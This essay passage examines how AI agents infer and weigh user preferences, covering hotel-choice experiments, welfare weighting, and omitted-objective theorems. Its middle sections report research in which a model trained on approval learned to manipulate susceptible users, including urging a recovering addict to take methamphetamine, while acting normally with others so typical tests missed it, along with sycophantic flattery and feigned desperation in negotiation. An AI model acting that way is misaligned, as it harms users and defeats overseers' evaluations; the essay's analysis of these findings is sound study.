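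That result doesn't fit well with the simplest account of engagement, in which companies serve hostile posts because hostility keeps people coming back. In an exploratory analysis in the same work, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If this holds up, a ranking system could drop much of the hostility with little loss of engagement. It would also mean that how much people use a platform barely reflects a difference they can feel.

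### When a model chooses for the user

An AI agent often has to choose before it knows much about its user. Its choices then imply a willingness to pay, even if nobody wrote one down. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, measured it by asking language models to choose a hotel room for a user from each of 240 pairs. The rooms differed in price and in six features, such as the view and whether the user could cancel. Reusens and colleagues fitted a standard model of choice to the answers. If a harbour view raised a room's chances as much as a HK$264 discount did, they counted the model as willing to pay HK$264 for the view. (HK$100 is about US$13.)

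The last column below comes from a 2015 study of people choosing rooms at a Hong Kong hotel.

| Extra paid per night, in HK$ | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

By those guests' standard, all three models would spend too little on the view and too much on the club, though any particular user may not resemble those guests. It is more worrying that the amounts changed so easily with the prompt's wording. Deleting the prompt's description of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved what the models would pay for access. Adding a line about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled what Gemini would pay for the view and more than quadrupled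 what the other two models would pay. A hotel could exploit this by writing longer descriptions of whatever it most wants to sell.

Information about the user often made the models overreact. After three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the price Gemini put on the club rose tenfold, to about HK$8,500 a night, although the most expensive room in the experiment cost HK$3,200. Gemini behaved as if she hardly cared what she spent, but her three choices, like the office worker's doughnuts, have many possible explanations. She may love hotel clubs, her employer may have been paying, or the cheaper rooms may have been worse in some way that mattered to her.

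Personas had a similar effect. When the prompt described a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheapest room, however small the saving. For a business traveller whose company was paying, its implied price for the club was HK$92,562. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from dividing by the weight Gemini gave to price, which produces enormous numbers when the weight is close to zero. It means that price had almost no effect on Gemini's choices for this traveller.

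An earlier experiment used discomforts instead of hotel rooms. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) offered six models money on their user's behalf in exchange for inconveniencing the user, and found the sum at which each model accepted half the time. For an extra hour's wait before an appointment, the sum was 20 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash and about €11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a 5-kilometre walk, it was €1.64 for Llama 3.3 and €22.25 for GPT-4o. For an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance, it was about €1 for Llama and about €149 for GPT-4o, while Mixtral refused even €1,000.

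Small changes in wording also affected the results. Asking in the first person cut GPT-4o's price for the hour's wait from €5.32 to €2.49, and asking in Chinese raised Llama's from 96 cents to more than €1,000. Some models turned down €1,000 for no wait, apparently because they treated free money as suspicious, but they did so less often when asked to reason before answering.

Developers have since replaced all six of those models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the hotel study, was also the least sensitive to rephrasing, so some of this instability may disappear with better models. Even a perfectly steady model would still need a figure for what an hour of the user's time is worth. If she hasn't given one, the agent will apply a default that she never chose and probably can't see. For a large purchase, asking her is little trouble by comparison.

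### When the system changes the preference it serves

So far, the user's wants have been fixed while the system tried to find them. A system that talks to someone every day can also change what that person wants, and if it does, their preferences are no longer a fixed target.

Micah Carroll and colleagues formalised this problem in 2024, in work that Kanwal and Tran summarise. In an ordinary model of an AI agent, the reward function stays the same whatever the agent does. Carroll and colleagues made the person's reward function part of the state of the world, so the agent's actions can change it.

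Suppose a man who loves chess opens a video app. The app can keep showing him chess, or it can gradually lead him to poker until poker is all he wants to watch. He now values a year of chess at 6 and a year of poker at 1. After the year of poker, he would value poker at 9 and chess at 2. The app should stick to chess if the standard is his present tastes. If its target is how satisfied he is at the end of the year, it should turn him into a poker fan, because 9 is more than 6, and he would be grateful for the change.

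Existing training methods favour one side of this conflict or another, though nobody decided that they should. According to Carroll and colleagues, methods that learn from demonstrations favour the tastes a person had before the system influenced them, RLHF favours her judgements after the interaction, and recommender systems favour whatever engages her at the moment.

Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might have. The rule stops the app from pushing poker, since the man's present self would be worse off. But it also rules out piano lessons for a girl who would rather watch cartoons now and would come to love playing. As Kanwal and Tran point out, doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and a system that followed it would often do nothing.

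#### Training on approval

Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training a language model on users' feedback would teach it to manipulate them. Another model played the users and rated the conversations. The trained model learned to say harmful things to the users who would reward it for them. In one conversation, it encouraged a recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week.

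Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to this kind of manipulation, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with nearly everyone else, so tests on typical users would have found little wrong. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, sometimes helped but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, but a milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes together had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

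Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the ratings and usage data. It later said it should have listened to the testers, and that in future it would be willing to block a release over such concerns even when the numbers were favourable.

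Later research with people suggests why ratings missed the problem. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would be rewarding flattery that made users less willing to repair their relationships, and the other people in those conflicts had no chance to rate the answers.

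Flattery can also hide an assistant's mistakes about its user. In the simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, people rely less on an assistant as its picture of their values goes out of date, unless it flatters them. If *d* is the distance between the person's values and the assistant's picture of them, the chance that she uses it is

$$P = e^{-\gamma(1-s)d^2}$$

Here *γ* is how sensitive she is to the mismatch and *s* is the degree of flattery, from 0 to just under 1. With *γ* at 5 and *d* at 0.5, she uses an honest assistant 29% of the time. Raising *s* to 0.8 brings this to 78%, although the assistant understands her no better. The equation assumes that flattery works this way and isn't evidence for it, but it shows how continued use could stop being a sign that an assistant serves someone well.

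#### Limits on influence

Influence isn't always manipulation. Teachers and friends change what people want all the time. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Kanwal and Tran therefore propose to govern influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They would have a system improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, subject to constraints. It shouldn't set her short-term urges against her longer-term commitments or add to her factual errors, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. She should also be able to look back at the end and endorse how things went.

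That last constraint is weak by itself, because the new poker fan endorses his year of poker. Their main protection against this is a budget for influence. Let *θₜ* stand for the person's preferences at time *t*, *π* for the system's policy and *π₀* for a baseline policy used for comparison. The system must keep the total difference between the preferences she would have under each policy within a limit *B*:

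$$\sum_{t} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

A second limit restricts how far her preferences can shift in a single step.

Whether an app passes depends largely on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others. With a human piano teacher as the baseline, the piano app passes as long as it changes the girl about as much as a teacher would. But the maker of the video app could argue for a baseline of ordinary television, which also advertises gambling. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that using no intervention as the baseline gives the wrong answer for someone whose preferences are already heading towards addiction or violence. They also don't specify the size of the budget, and nobody has yet measured preferences well enough to enforce one.

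Ruan (2026) moves further from preferences in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. She argues that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create, so people's choices aren't always independent evidence of their welfare. She would count something as valuable to the extent that it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, and treat prices and choices as partial signals of this.

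### The case for relying on behaviour anyway

Defenders of preference-based targets can reply that their critics also have only people's behaviour as evidence. The Twitter users who disliked angry politics said so by ticking boxes, which is also behaviour and takes less time than scrolling. Researchers who measure flourishing mostly ask people how their lives are going. An AI that predicts what someone would want on reflection has to learn from that person's answers and past regrets. Even gamblers who ask casinos to turn them away reveal that wish through a choice. On this view, the doughnuts and the celebrity clips show that one kind of data can mislead, and the answer is to collect several kinds.

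This reply refutes the view that an AI could bypass behaviour altogether. But someone still has to decide which to believe when the office worker's Monday order and his afternoon snack conflict, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that more observations won't settle the question without an assumption about his errors. A developer who uses viewing time as the target has made such an assumption in the company's favour. People who have had little for a long time may also have learned to ask for little, so their choices, ratings and payments could all agree and still mislead.

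Developers could test some of this disagreement by giving people a month with each of two feeds, one ranked by viewing time and the other by their stated preferences, and then letting them choose which to keep for the following year. The critics' case against viewing time would be much weaker if most people kept the feed ranked by it. If most chose the other feed, viewing time would be a poor target even by the standard of people's own choices.

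Before the 2018 US elections, researchers paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks. Kanwal and Tran cite the experiment because the paid group reported greater well-being than those who stayed on. The paid group also kept using Facebook less after the payments stopped. Critics of relying on choices to show what people want can argue that the group's earlier use overstated what Facebook was worth to them. Defenders can answer that these users corrected the mistake through their own choices once they had tried the alternative.

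An experiment like this works only if people don't change much during it. It couldn't settle the case of the chess player, because the app would have changed the tastes behind his final choice. Researchers could measure how much his tastes had changed by comparing him with similar players who never used the app. But to say whether he was better off as a poker fan, they would have to rely on the preferences he had before using the app or on some standard other than his preferences.

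## How a money measure treats people with little to spend

Even if people's payments showed exactly what they wanted, adding the payments up would favour people with more money. Suppose two neighbours have equally bad migraines and hear the same drill. One would pay $500 for an hour's silence, but the other would pay only $25 because she needs the rest of her money for food.

Let *v* be how much a person's wellbeing would rise if she got some small thing she wants, and let λ be how much it would rise if she got one more dollar. Economists call λ her *marginal utility of income*. She will keep raising her bid until the dollars she gives up are worth as much to her as the thing itself, so

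$$\lambda \times \text{WTP} = v, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{WTP} = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

The neighbours have the same *v*, but an extra dollar is worth twenty times as much to the second neighbour, so she bids a twentieth as much. A system that maximises dollar-weighted welfare therefore gives her wellbeing a twentieth of the weight it gives her neighbour's.

Multiplying each bid by λ would undo this. Nobody can observe λ, so economists usually assume that it falls with income at a steady rate, which gives the standard distributional weight:

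$$\text{weight} = \left(\frac{\text{reference income}}{\text{own income}}\right)^{\eta}$$

The exponent η sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. Doubling someone's income halves what an extra dollar is worth to them if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues for weights on the grounds that, with the right η, a weighted dollar stands for the same amount of wellbeing whoever holds it.

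In the party example, the user earns twenty times as much as the tenant. If η is 1 and the user's income is the reference, the tenant's $200 counts as $4,000 against the user's $1,000, so the party is off. (This amounts to comparing bids as shares of income. The tenant would give up 1% of a year's income and the user a quarter of 1%.) The verdict changes once

$$20^{\eta} \times 200 > 1{,}000$$

which happens when η passes about 0.54.

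Yearly income may not show how short of money someone is. The tenant would pay $200 for quiet but ask $1,200 to give it up. If η is 1 and the tenant can draw on a full year's income of $20,000, those two figures should be within about $2 of each other. Both would make sense if the tenant had $240 left until payday, because paying $200 would cut that to a sixth, receiving $1,200 would multiply it by six, and at η = 1 the loss and the gain in welfare are the same size. The gap could also come from attachment to what one already has. But if it comes from a shortage of cash, a weight based on yearly income is too small.

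### The weights governments use

In *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, tells officials how to apply this formula. It sets η at 1.3 and uses the national median income, adjusted for household size, as the reference. An extra £1,000 counts as about £2,460 for a group on half the median income and about £410 for a group on twice the median. Officials who use weights must also show the unweighted figures, so that ministers can see what difference the weights make.

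The Treasury uses a different value of η when it compares people alive now with people in the future, who will probably be richer. Its companion guide, *Discounting* (2026), lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 and adopts 1.0. Using 1.3 would raise the yearly discount rate from 3.5% to 4.1%, and a £100 benefit thirty years from now would count as £30 today instead of £36. The Treasury therefore assumes that the value of an extra pound falls faster with income when it compares rich and poor people today than when it compares present and future people, although the formula treats both comparisons the same way.

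The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) added weights as an option when it revised its guidance on regulation, *Circular A-4*, in 2023, and set η at 1.4. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who reviewed the draft, wanted OMB to drop the weights. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, he objects that they divert cost-benefit analysis from its purpose of testing efficiency. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, by another reviewer, reports that most of the reviewers thought the changes to distributional analysis were ill-advised.

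Spending to protect property is an example of what worries them. Suppose a sea wall would save a $100,000 boathouse whose owner has four times the median income. At η = 1.4, the loss counts as about $14,000, so the government shouldn't spend $20,000 of ordinary taxpayers' money on the wall, even if the owner would gladly pay for it. For a family on half the median income, a $10,000 loss counts as about $26,000, so the government could spend $25,000 to prevent it, though the family would surely rather have the $25,000.

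The party would stop under any of these official values. The tenant's $200 counts as $4,000 at 1.0, about $9,800 at 1.3 and about $13,300 at 1.4. The choice of value matters more in closer cases. Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that this choice has to rest on judgement. The several ways to estimate how an extra dollar's value changes with income all need strong assumptions, because nobody has an objective way to compare one person's wellbeing with another's.

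Governments mostly apply weights to large groups, where errors about individuals partly cancel. An AI agent settling one dispute doesn't have that advantage. A student with a tiny income may have rich parents, and a surgeon may be heavily in debt. Weights would also give people a reason to cheat. If a dollar from the tenant counts as twenty, a rich user could pay a poor friend to bid for them.

It can even be hard to tell who gains. The British transport department's study *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits in one market pass into others. For instance, a faster train to a poor district may raise rents there, so that landlords get much of the benefit that was weighted as if it went to their tenants.

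### The price of preventing a death

Suppose 10,000 people in a rich town each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from traffic this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists call this figure the *value of a statistical life*. In a poorer town, where people have less to spare, each might pay $200 for the same reduction in risk, and the figure would be $2 million. A system routing delivery vans to maximise dollar-weighted welfare would send them through the poorer town even if that caused four deaths there for every one it prevented in the richer town.

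Few people accept a measure that explicitly values poor people's lives less than rich people's. In 1995, economists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued a death at about $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones, and several governments protested. American regulators avoid the problem within the United States by using one average figure for everybody.

Weights don't automatically make the deaths equal either. Suppose people's willingness to pay for safety rises with income *y* at a rate ε. Then the weighted value of preventing a death varies as

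$$y^{\varepsilon} \times y^{-\eta} = y^{\varepsilon - \eta}$$

The two effects cancel only if ε and η are equal. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* distinguishes between assuming that they cancel completely and using the evidence on how the value of a statistical life varies with income. If ε were 0.6 and η 1.4, preventing the death of someone on half the median income would count 1.7 times as much as preventing the death of someone on the median, and preventing the death of someone on four times the median would count a third as much. I doubt that many people who object to the unweighted figures would prefer these weighted ones. They want deaths to count equally, and the simplest way to do that is to count deaths.

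### Derek's book

The best-known argument over whether dollar totals matter at all took place between two lawyers around 1980. One of them, Richard Posner, had proposed that judges maximise society's *wealth*, meaning the dollar value of everything in it. He valued a thing at what its owner would ask for it, or at what somebody else would pay if that was more.

Posner knew what this implied for the poor. In one of his examples, a poor family's child will be a dwarf without a scarce hormone that the family can't afford. A rich family buys it to make a child of normal height a few inches taller. Posner granted that the hormone would bring more happiness to the poor family, but held that it was more valuable, in his sense, to the rich one. He proposed maximising wealth instead of happiness, partly because he thought that maximising happiness would protect people's rights too little.

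Ronald Dworkin replied in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). In his example, Derek is poor and sick, and a certain book is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it, on the off chance that he might read it one day. If a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya for nothing, wealth rises by a dollar. Dworkin argued that this makes the society better in no respect at all. Most critics would make the weaker claim that the unfairness outweighs the gain in wealth.

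Posner answered that the law should make Amartya buy the book, since he and its owner can easily trade. Posner wanted courts to imitate the market only where bargaining costs too much. He also defended wealth as a means, because a system that rewards people for producing what others will pay for tends to encourage hard work and leave people free. By 1990 he was defending wealth maximisation mainly as a practical guide for judges.

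I think Dworkin is right that a higher dollar total has no value in itself. The total can be a useful sign that people are getting what they want, but his example removes everything it normally indicates, and nothing worth having is left. The reply about trade still matters for AI agents. If they make bargaining as easy as Krier hopes, Amartya's agent can offer Derek $2.50 for the book, and Derek will accept. Both will be better off by their own standards, but Derek will still have lost one of his few comforts because he couldn't afford medicine, and bargaining over the book won't fix that.

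### Leaving it to the tax system

People who care a great deal about poverty can still favour unweighted sums. In 1994, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that legal rules should aim at efficiency and that governments should redistribute through taxes and benefits. The party is worth $1,000 to the user, and stopping it is worth $200 to the tenant. Suppose the party goes ahead, and the government taxes the user an extra $400 and gives it to the tenant. Compared with no party, the user is $600 better off and the tenant is $200 better off.

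Taxes discourage work, but Kaplow and Shavell pointed out that rules favouring the poor do too. If a person's wishes count for less each time he gets a raise, the raise is worth less to him, just as if the government had taxed it. A tax that took the same amount would discourage work equally, but it wouldn't require anyone to cancel a party worth $1,000 to protect $200 worth of someone else's sleep.

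This argument limits how large the weights can be. Suppose it costs people like the user $1.50 to get $1 to people like the tenant through the tax system, allowing for paperwork and lost work. Then no rule should cost the user more than $1.50 for each dollar of benefit to the tenant, because a tax could provide the same benefit for less. The tenant's $200 counts as $300 at most, so the party should go ahead. Stopping it would be the better way to help the tenant only if getting them $1 through taxes cost more than $5.

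Critics have questioned the comparison. Christine Jolls argued in 1998 that a legal rule may discourage work less than a tax does, because people may respond less to a small chance of owing higher damages than to a tax they see on every payslip. Chris Sanchirico argued in 2000 that legal rules can sometimes account for differences between people that an income tax misses. These are good points, but I don't think they could justify a weight of 20 where the tax system works reasonably well.

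Kaplow and Shavell's argument depends on someone changing the tax, because they compare a weighted rule with an unweighted rule combined with a transfer. If a developer takes the weights out of its agents and no legislature changes the tax, the user gets to hold the party and the tenant sleeps badly without receiving a transfer. Developers can't levy taxes, and a legislature is unlikely to notice that agents have begun to settle noise disputes in favour of people with money.

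A defender can reply that legislatures monitor the overall gap between rich and poor, even if they never hear about noisy parties. If agents made life worse for the poor in many small ways, voters would eventually demand higher benefits. By the same reasoning, if agents gave poor people's dollars heavy weights, richer voters might demand lower taxes, and the tenant would end up with more quiet but less cash. The weight an agent should give the tenant's dollars therefore depends on a prediction about whether taxes will adjust. It should be something like 1.5 if they will, but the formula's 20 or 49 is closer to right if they won't.

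The reply fails when the losers live abroad, because they don't share a treasury with the winners. In 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo arguing that more polluting industry should move to poor countries, partly because illness costs the least in lost earnings where wages are lowest. He later said the memo was meant to be ironic, but its arithmetic was sound if a dollar counts the same everywhere. Krier similarly observes that a big polluter will find it easier to build something hideous beside a Brazilian slum than beside a rich American beach resort, even where the slum is the worse place for it.

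Official weights don't usually help with comparisons across countries. The Green Book, for example, assesses costs and benefits for UK society as a whole. If a government applied η = 1.3 across borders, a dollar lost by someone living on $1,000 a year would count about 160 times as much as a dollar gained by someone on $50,000. No government acts as if it accepted this. An AI company with users in a hundred countries has no national treasury to set its weights, so it would have to decide for itself how much of that difference to accept.

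### People who can't bid

A baby who needs quiet has no money. Her parents can bid for her, but rich parents will bid more, so a poor family's baby gets less sleep. Weights can correct for the parents' income only if the parents bid. If an agent treats the baby as a bidder in her own right, the weighting formula divides by her income of zero. Her bid is also zero, so her weighted bid is undefined, and the designer has to estimate directly how the noise affects her.

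People who haven't been born can't bid either, so officials have to decide how much benefits to them should count. The Treasury discounts future benefits by 3.5% a year: 2 points because it expects future people to be richer, 1 for the risk of catastrophe, and half a point for impatience. The rate falls for the more distant future. A benefit worth £1 million to people a hundred years from now counts as about £51,000. For projects lasting more than fifty years, the Treasury also asks officials to repeat the calculation without the allowance for impatience, which raises the figure to about £77,000.

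The Treasury discounts benefits to health and life at a lower rate of 1.5%, because it assumes that an extra year of life won't be worth less to people because they are richer. Critics of the climate panel wanted a similar approach in 1995, but applied across countries instead of across time.

Animals fare worse than children under a money measure because no one is obliged to spend money on their behalf. The measure counts a hen's suffering at whatever people would pay to prevent it, which depends on how many people care and how rich they are. If a millionaire takes an interest in hens but not in pigs, only the hens' suffering counts for more in dollars, even though neither animal's suffering has changed.

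### Learning to ask for little

Weights correct for how much money people have, but not for how much they have learned to want. Suppose a second tenant also lives on $20,000 but grew up in noisy hostels and has never had a quiet room. This tenant would pay only $20 for one. At η = 1 that counts as $400, so the user's party goes ahead.

Amartya Sen has long objected to measuring welfare by satisfaction or desire, because people who live with hardship for years, such as landless labourers or wives dominated by their husbands, often take pleasure in small mercies and stop wishing for what they can't get. Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows there were generally among the most deprived people, but only 2.5% of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with nearly half of the widowers.

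Jon Elster studied how this happens in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called this *adaptive preference formation*. Because it happens without the person noticing, he distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Buddhist or a Stoic might. The second tenant may never have thought of quiet as something someone in their position could have.

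In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes a woman she met in India who had carried bricks for years for less than men earned for easier work, and who hadn't complained because she thought this was how things were. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure a minimum of certain *capabilities* for everyone, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, whether or not people ask for them.

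This can be insulting to the people it is supposed to help. Many deaf and disabled people say that their lives are good, and they resent being told that they have merely adapted. They may be right, since adapting can reduce the loss itself. The second tenant may sleep through noise that would keep others awake. An agent could check how much sleep the tenant loses. If it is four hours, the same as the first tenant would lose, the low bid reflects low expectations. If it is twenty minutes, the bid is probably about right.

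Loyal agents could make the problem worse. An agent that negotiates a salary for someone who has always been underpaid will learn from her history that she accepts low offers. It would serve her better if it also told her what other people are paid.

### An agent for everyone

Krier accepts that wealth affects what people will pay. His example is a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now. He offers several remedies:

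- The state or charities could provide a basic agent to anyone who can't afford one, much as courts provide public defenders. Krier mentions a possible "right to an agent".
- People could get *agent vouchers*, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers. They would be generous for voting, health care and education, but wouldn't cover quarrels about parking or lawn ornaments.
- Everyone could get a basic allowance of computing power to spend as they like, so that no official has to decide which uses are essential.

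He expects these to be cheap because the cost of agents should keep falling. He also notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

The first two remedies give people a better advocate but no more money, so the tenant still has only $200 to offer, however good the agent. Good representation helps most when a person already owns something others want. If the tenant had a right to quiet and would accept $300 to waive it, a skilled agent might get $900 from the user where a clumsy one would get $350. Starting entitlements therefore matter at least as much as the agents, and Krier leaves the entitlements to existing law and democratic politics.

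The allowance could do more if people could bid with it. Suppose everyone got 1,000 credits a year that they could spend on disputes with neighbours but couldn't sell. A user who spent 300 on a party and a tenant who spent 300 on a quiet night would each have 700 left for other disputes. In a 1981 article, Dworkin similarly imagined shipwrecked people dividing up an island by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells. He accepted bidding but objected to people bidding with unequal means. If people could sell their credits, the tenant might well sell them to the user to pay the rent, and the difference in their wealth would matter again.

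A reader commenting at the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, worries that a world with contracts for everything might still favour whoever has the better agent, which would usually be the rich, and that agents may differ in intelligence much more than people do. The comparison with phones doesn't answer this. A call from a cheap phone is as good as a call from an expensive one, but in a negotiation it matters whether your agent is better than the other side's. If everyone's agent becomes ten times as capable, people with worse agents are still at a disadvantage.

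In 2025 Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models act for buyers and sellers of consumer goods, and found that different models got significantly different results for the people they represented. Some agents also overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. Tactics can also affect results. Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model could improve its payoff by about 20% against GPT-4 by pretending to be desperate. If real agents learned to discount such pleas, people who were truly desperate would find it harder to be believed.

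### How models divide things up

A developer might prefer to let a model judge between the user and the tenant without bids. In 2025, researchers tested how models divide things among others, but not among rich and poor people.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, asked 20 language models to distribute tasks, such as maths problems, among 12 smaller models of varying ability. Receiving a task counted as a benefit, like getting work. Giving most tasks to the most capable recipients produced more correct answers relative to the computing cost, but left the others with little to do. Shi and colleagues measured equality on a scale from 0, where one recipient gets everything, to 1, where all get the same.

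| Who handed out the tasks | Equality | Correct answers per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.42 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 54 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 34 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 39 |
| Rule: the best performers so far | 0.25 | 122 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour output at the expense of equality. The models leaned further that way when told to keep their reasoning short, and allocated somewhat more equally when promised rewards for doing so or threatened with penalties. But they weren't good at producing output. GPT-5's allocations were much less equal than random choice, yet achieved little more than a third of what the simple performance rule did. This is partly because several of the strongest models trusted the public ratings they saw at the start more than the recipients'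 actual results. That looks to me more like poor judgement than a moral preference for efficiency.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared four older models with people. In one problem, three people have to share three goods and 5 units of money, and each unit is worth one point to each of them.

| | First good | Second good | Third good |
|---|---|---|---|
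| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Person 1 gets the first good, Person 2 the second and Person 3 the third, they have 45, 40 and 45 points. Giving all the money to Person 2 brings everyone to 45. More than half of the human participants proposed this. GPT-4o did so 8% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never. The highest possible total is 140 instead of 135, but reaching it requires giving Person 3 two goods and Person 1 none. When GPT-4o chose from a list of divisions, it usually picked the equal one, so it may have had more trouble finding a fair division than recognising one.

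Neither experiment shows how a model would treat the tenant. The totals in the first are correct answers per unit of cost, and those in the second are points the researchers assigned. Nobody in the problem is rich or poor, and a unit of money adds one point for everyone, which is the same as setting η to 0.

Researchers could measure a model's η by telling it the user's and the tenant's incomes, holding the user's bid at $1,000, and lowering the tenant's bid until the model stopped favoring the tenant. A model that switched at $1,000 would be weighting every dollar equally. One that switched at $50 would be using an η of about 1, since the user's income is 20 times the tenant's. The test would be most informative if the researchers first left out the incomes to see whether the model asked for them.

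## Can harm to third parties be priced?

An agent could weight everyone's income correctly and still ignore the tenant next door if its target left the tenant out. The omission does little damage while the agent can barely book a caterer. A more capable agent finds the powerful sound system, the gap in the noise ordinance and the weekend when the landlord is away, each of which benefits the user slightly at the tenant's expense.

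Economists usually propose putting a price on the harm, so that even an agent that cares only about its user's money has a reason to avoid causing it. This works much better for some harms than for others.

### What happens to whatever the target leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about such omissions. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources prevent them from all increasing together indefinitely. She gives a robot a score based on only some of these features, and the robot changes the world to raise it.

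In their example, the designer of a recommender system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and her utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose none of the amounts can fall below zero, and she tells the system to raise only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure.

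| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the designer's utility rises and then falls below where it began. If a weak system had stopped at the middle stage, she would have been delighted with it.

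Diversity and well-being end at zero because the system can keep improving its score by reducing them. As long as diversity is above its minimum, for example, the system can give up a little more of it and use the attention this frees to raise revenue.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that there need be no limit to how bad the result is. Pick any level of utility, however low, and the robot will eventually push the person below it, on these assumptions:

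- The features draw on a shared limit, so raising one for ever means lowering another.
- Any extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad for the person. Roughly, this holds if each further gain in a feature is worth less to her, or takes more from the other features, than the last.
- An omitted feature can fall far enough to outweigh all the gains.
- The robot keeps pursuing the same score, and nobody corrects it.

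The theorem is about things a person cares about but didn't mention. It covers third parties if the utility is society's and the score is the user's. The user and the tenant then share a limit, because they can't have music and quiet in the same hour. A stranger in another city doesn't share that limit, so leaving the stranger out does no harm. The tenant can lose at most one night's sleep to a party, so the theorem doesn't predict unlimited harm from an agent that plans parties.

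One remedy in the paper is to make the robot hold constant every feature omitted from its score. Any rise in the score is then a real gain, but an engineer would have to make the robot leave alone things that nobody had listed. The other remedy is for the person to keep revising the score so that it covers whatever matters most to her at the time. This helps only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly relative to how fast she reacts. In the paper's model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

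Prices need the same kind of revision. The tenant might ask $100 for the first lost hour of sleep and $550 for the fourth, so a charge that was right for the first hour would be far too low for the fourth.

A score that includes everyone can still go wrong if it gives a little credit for the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal with a large reward, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If its score gives a twentieth of that reward for waiting at a step on the way, the agent gets a higher average score by waiting there forever, so it never reaches the goal. Similarly, a charity's agent that got slight credit for money in the bank might never give any away.

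### Customers, voters and people off TikTok

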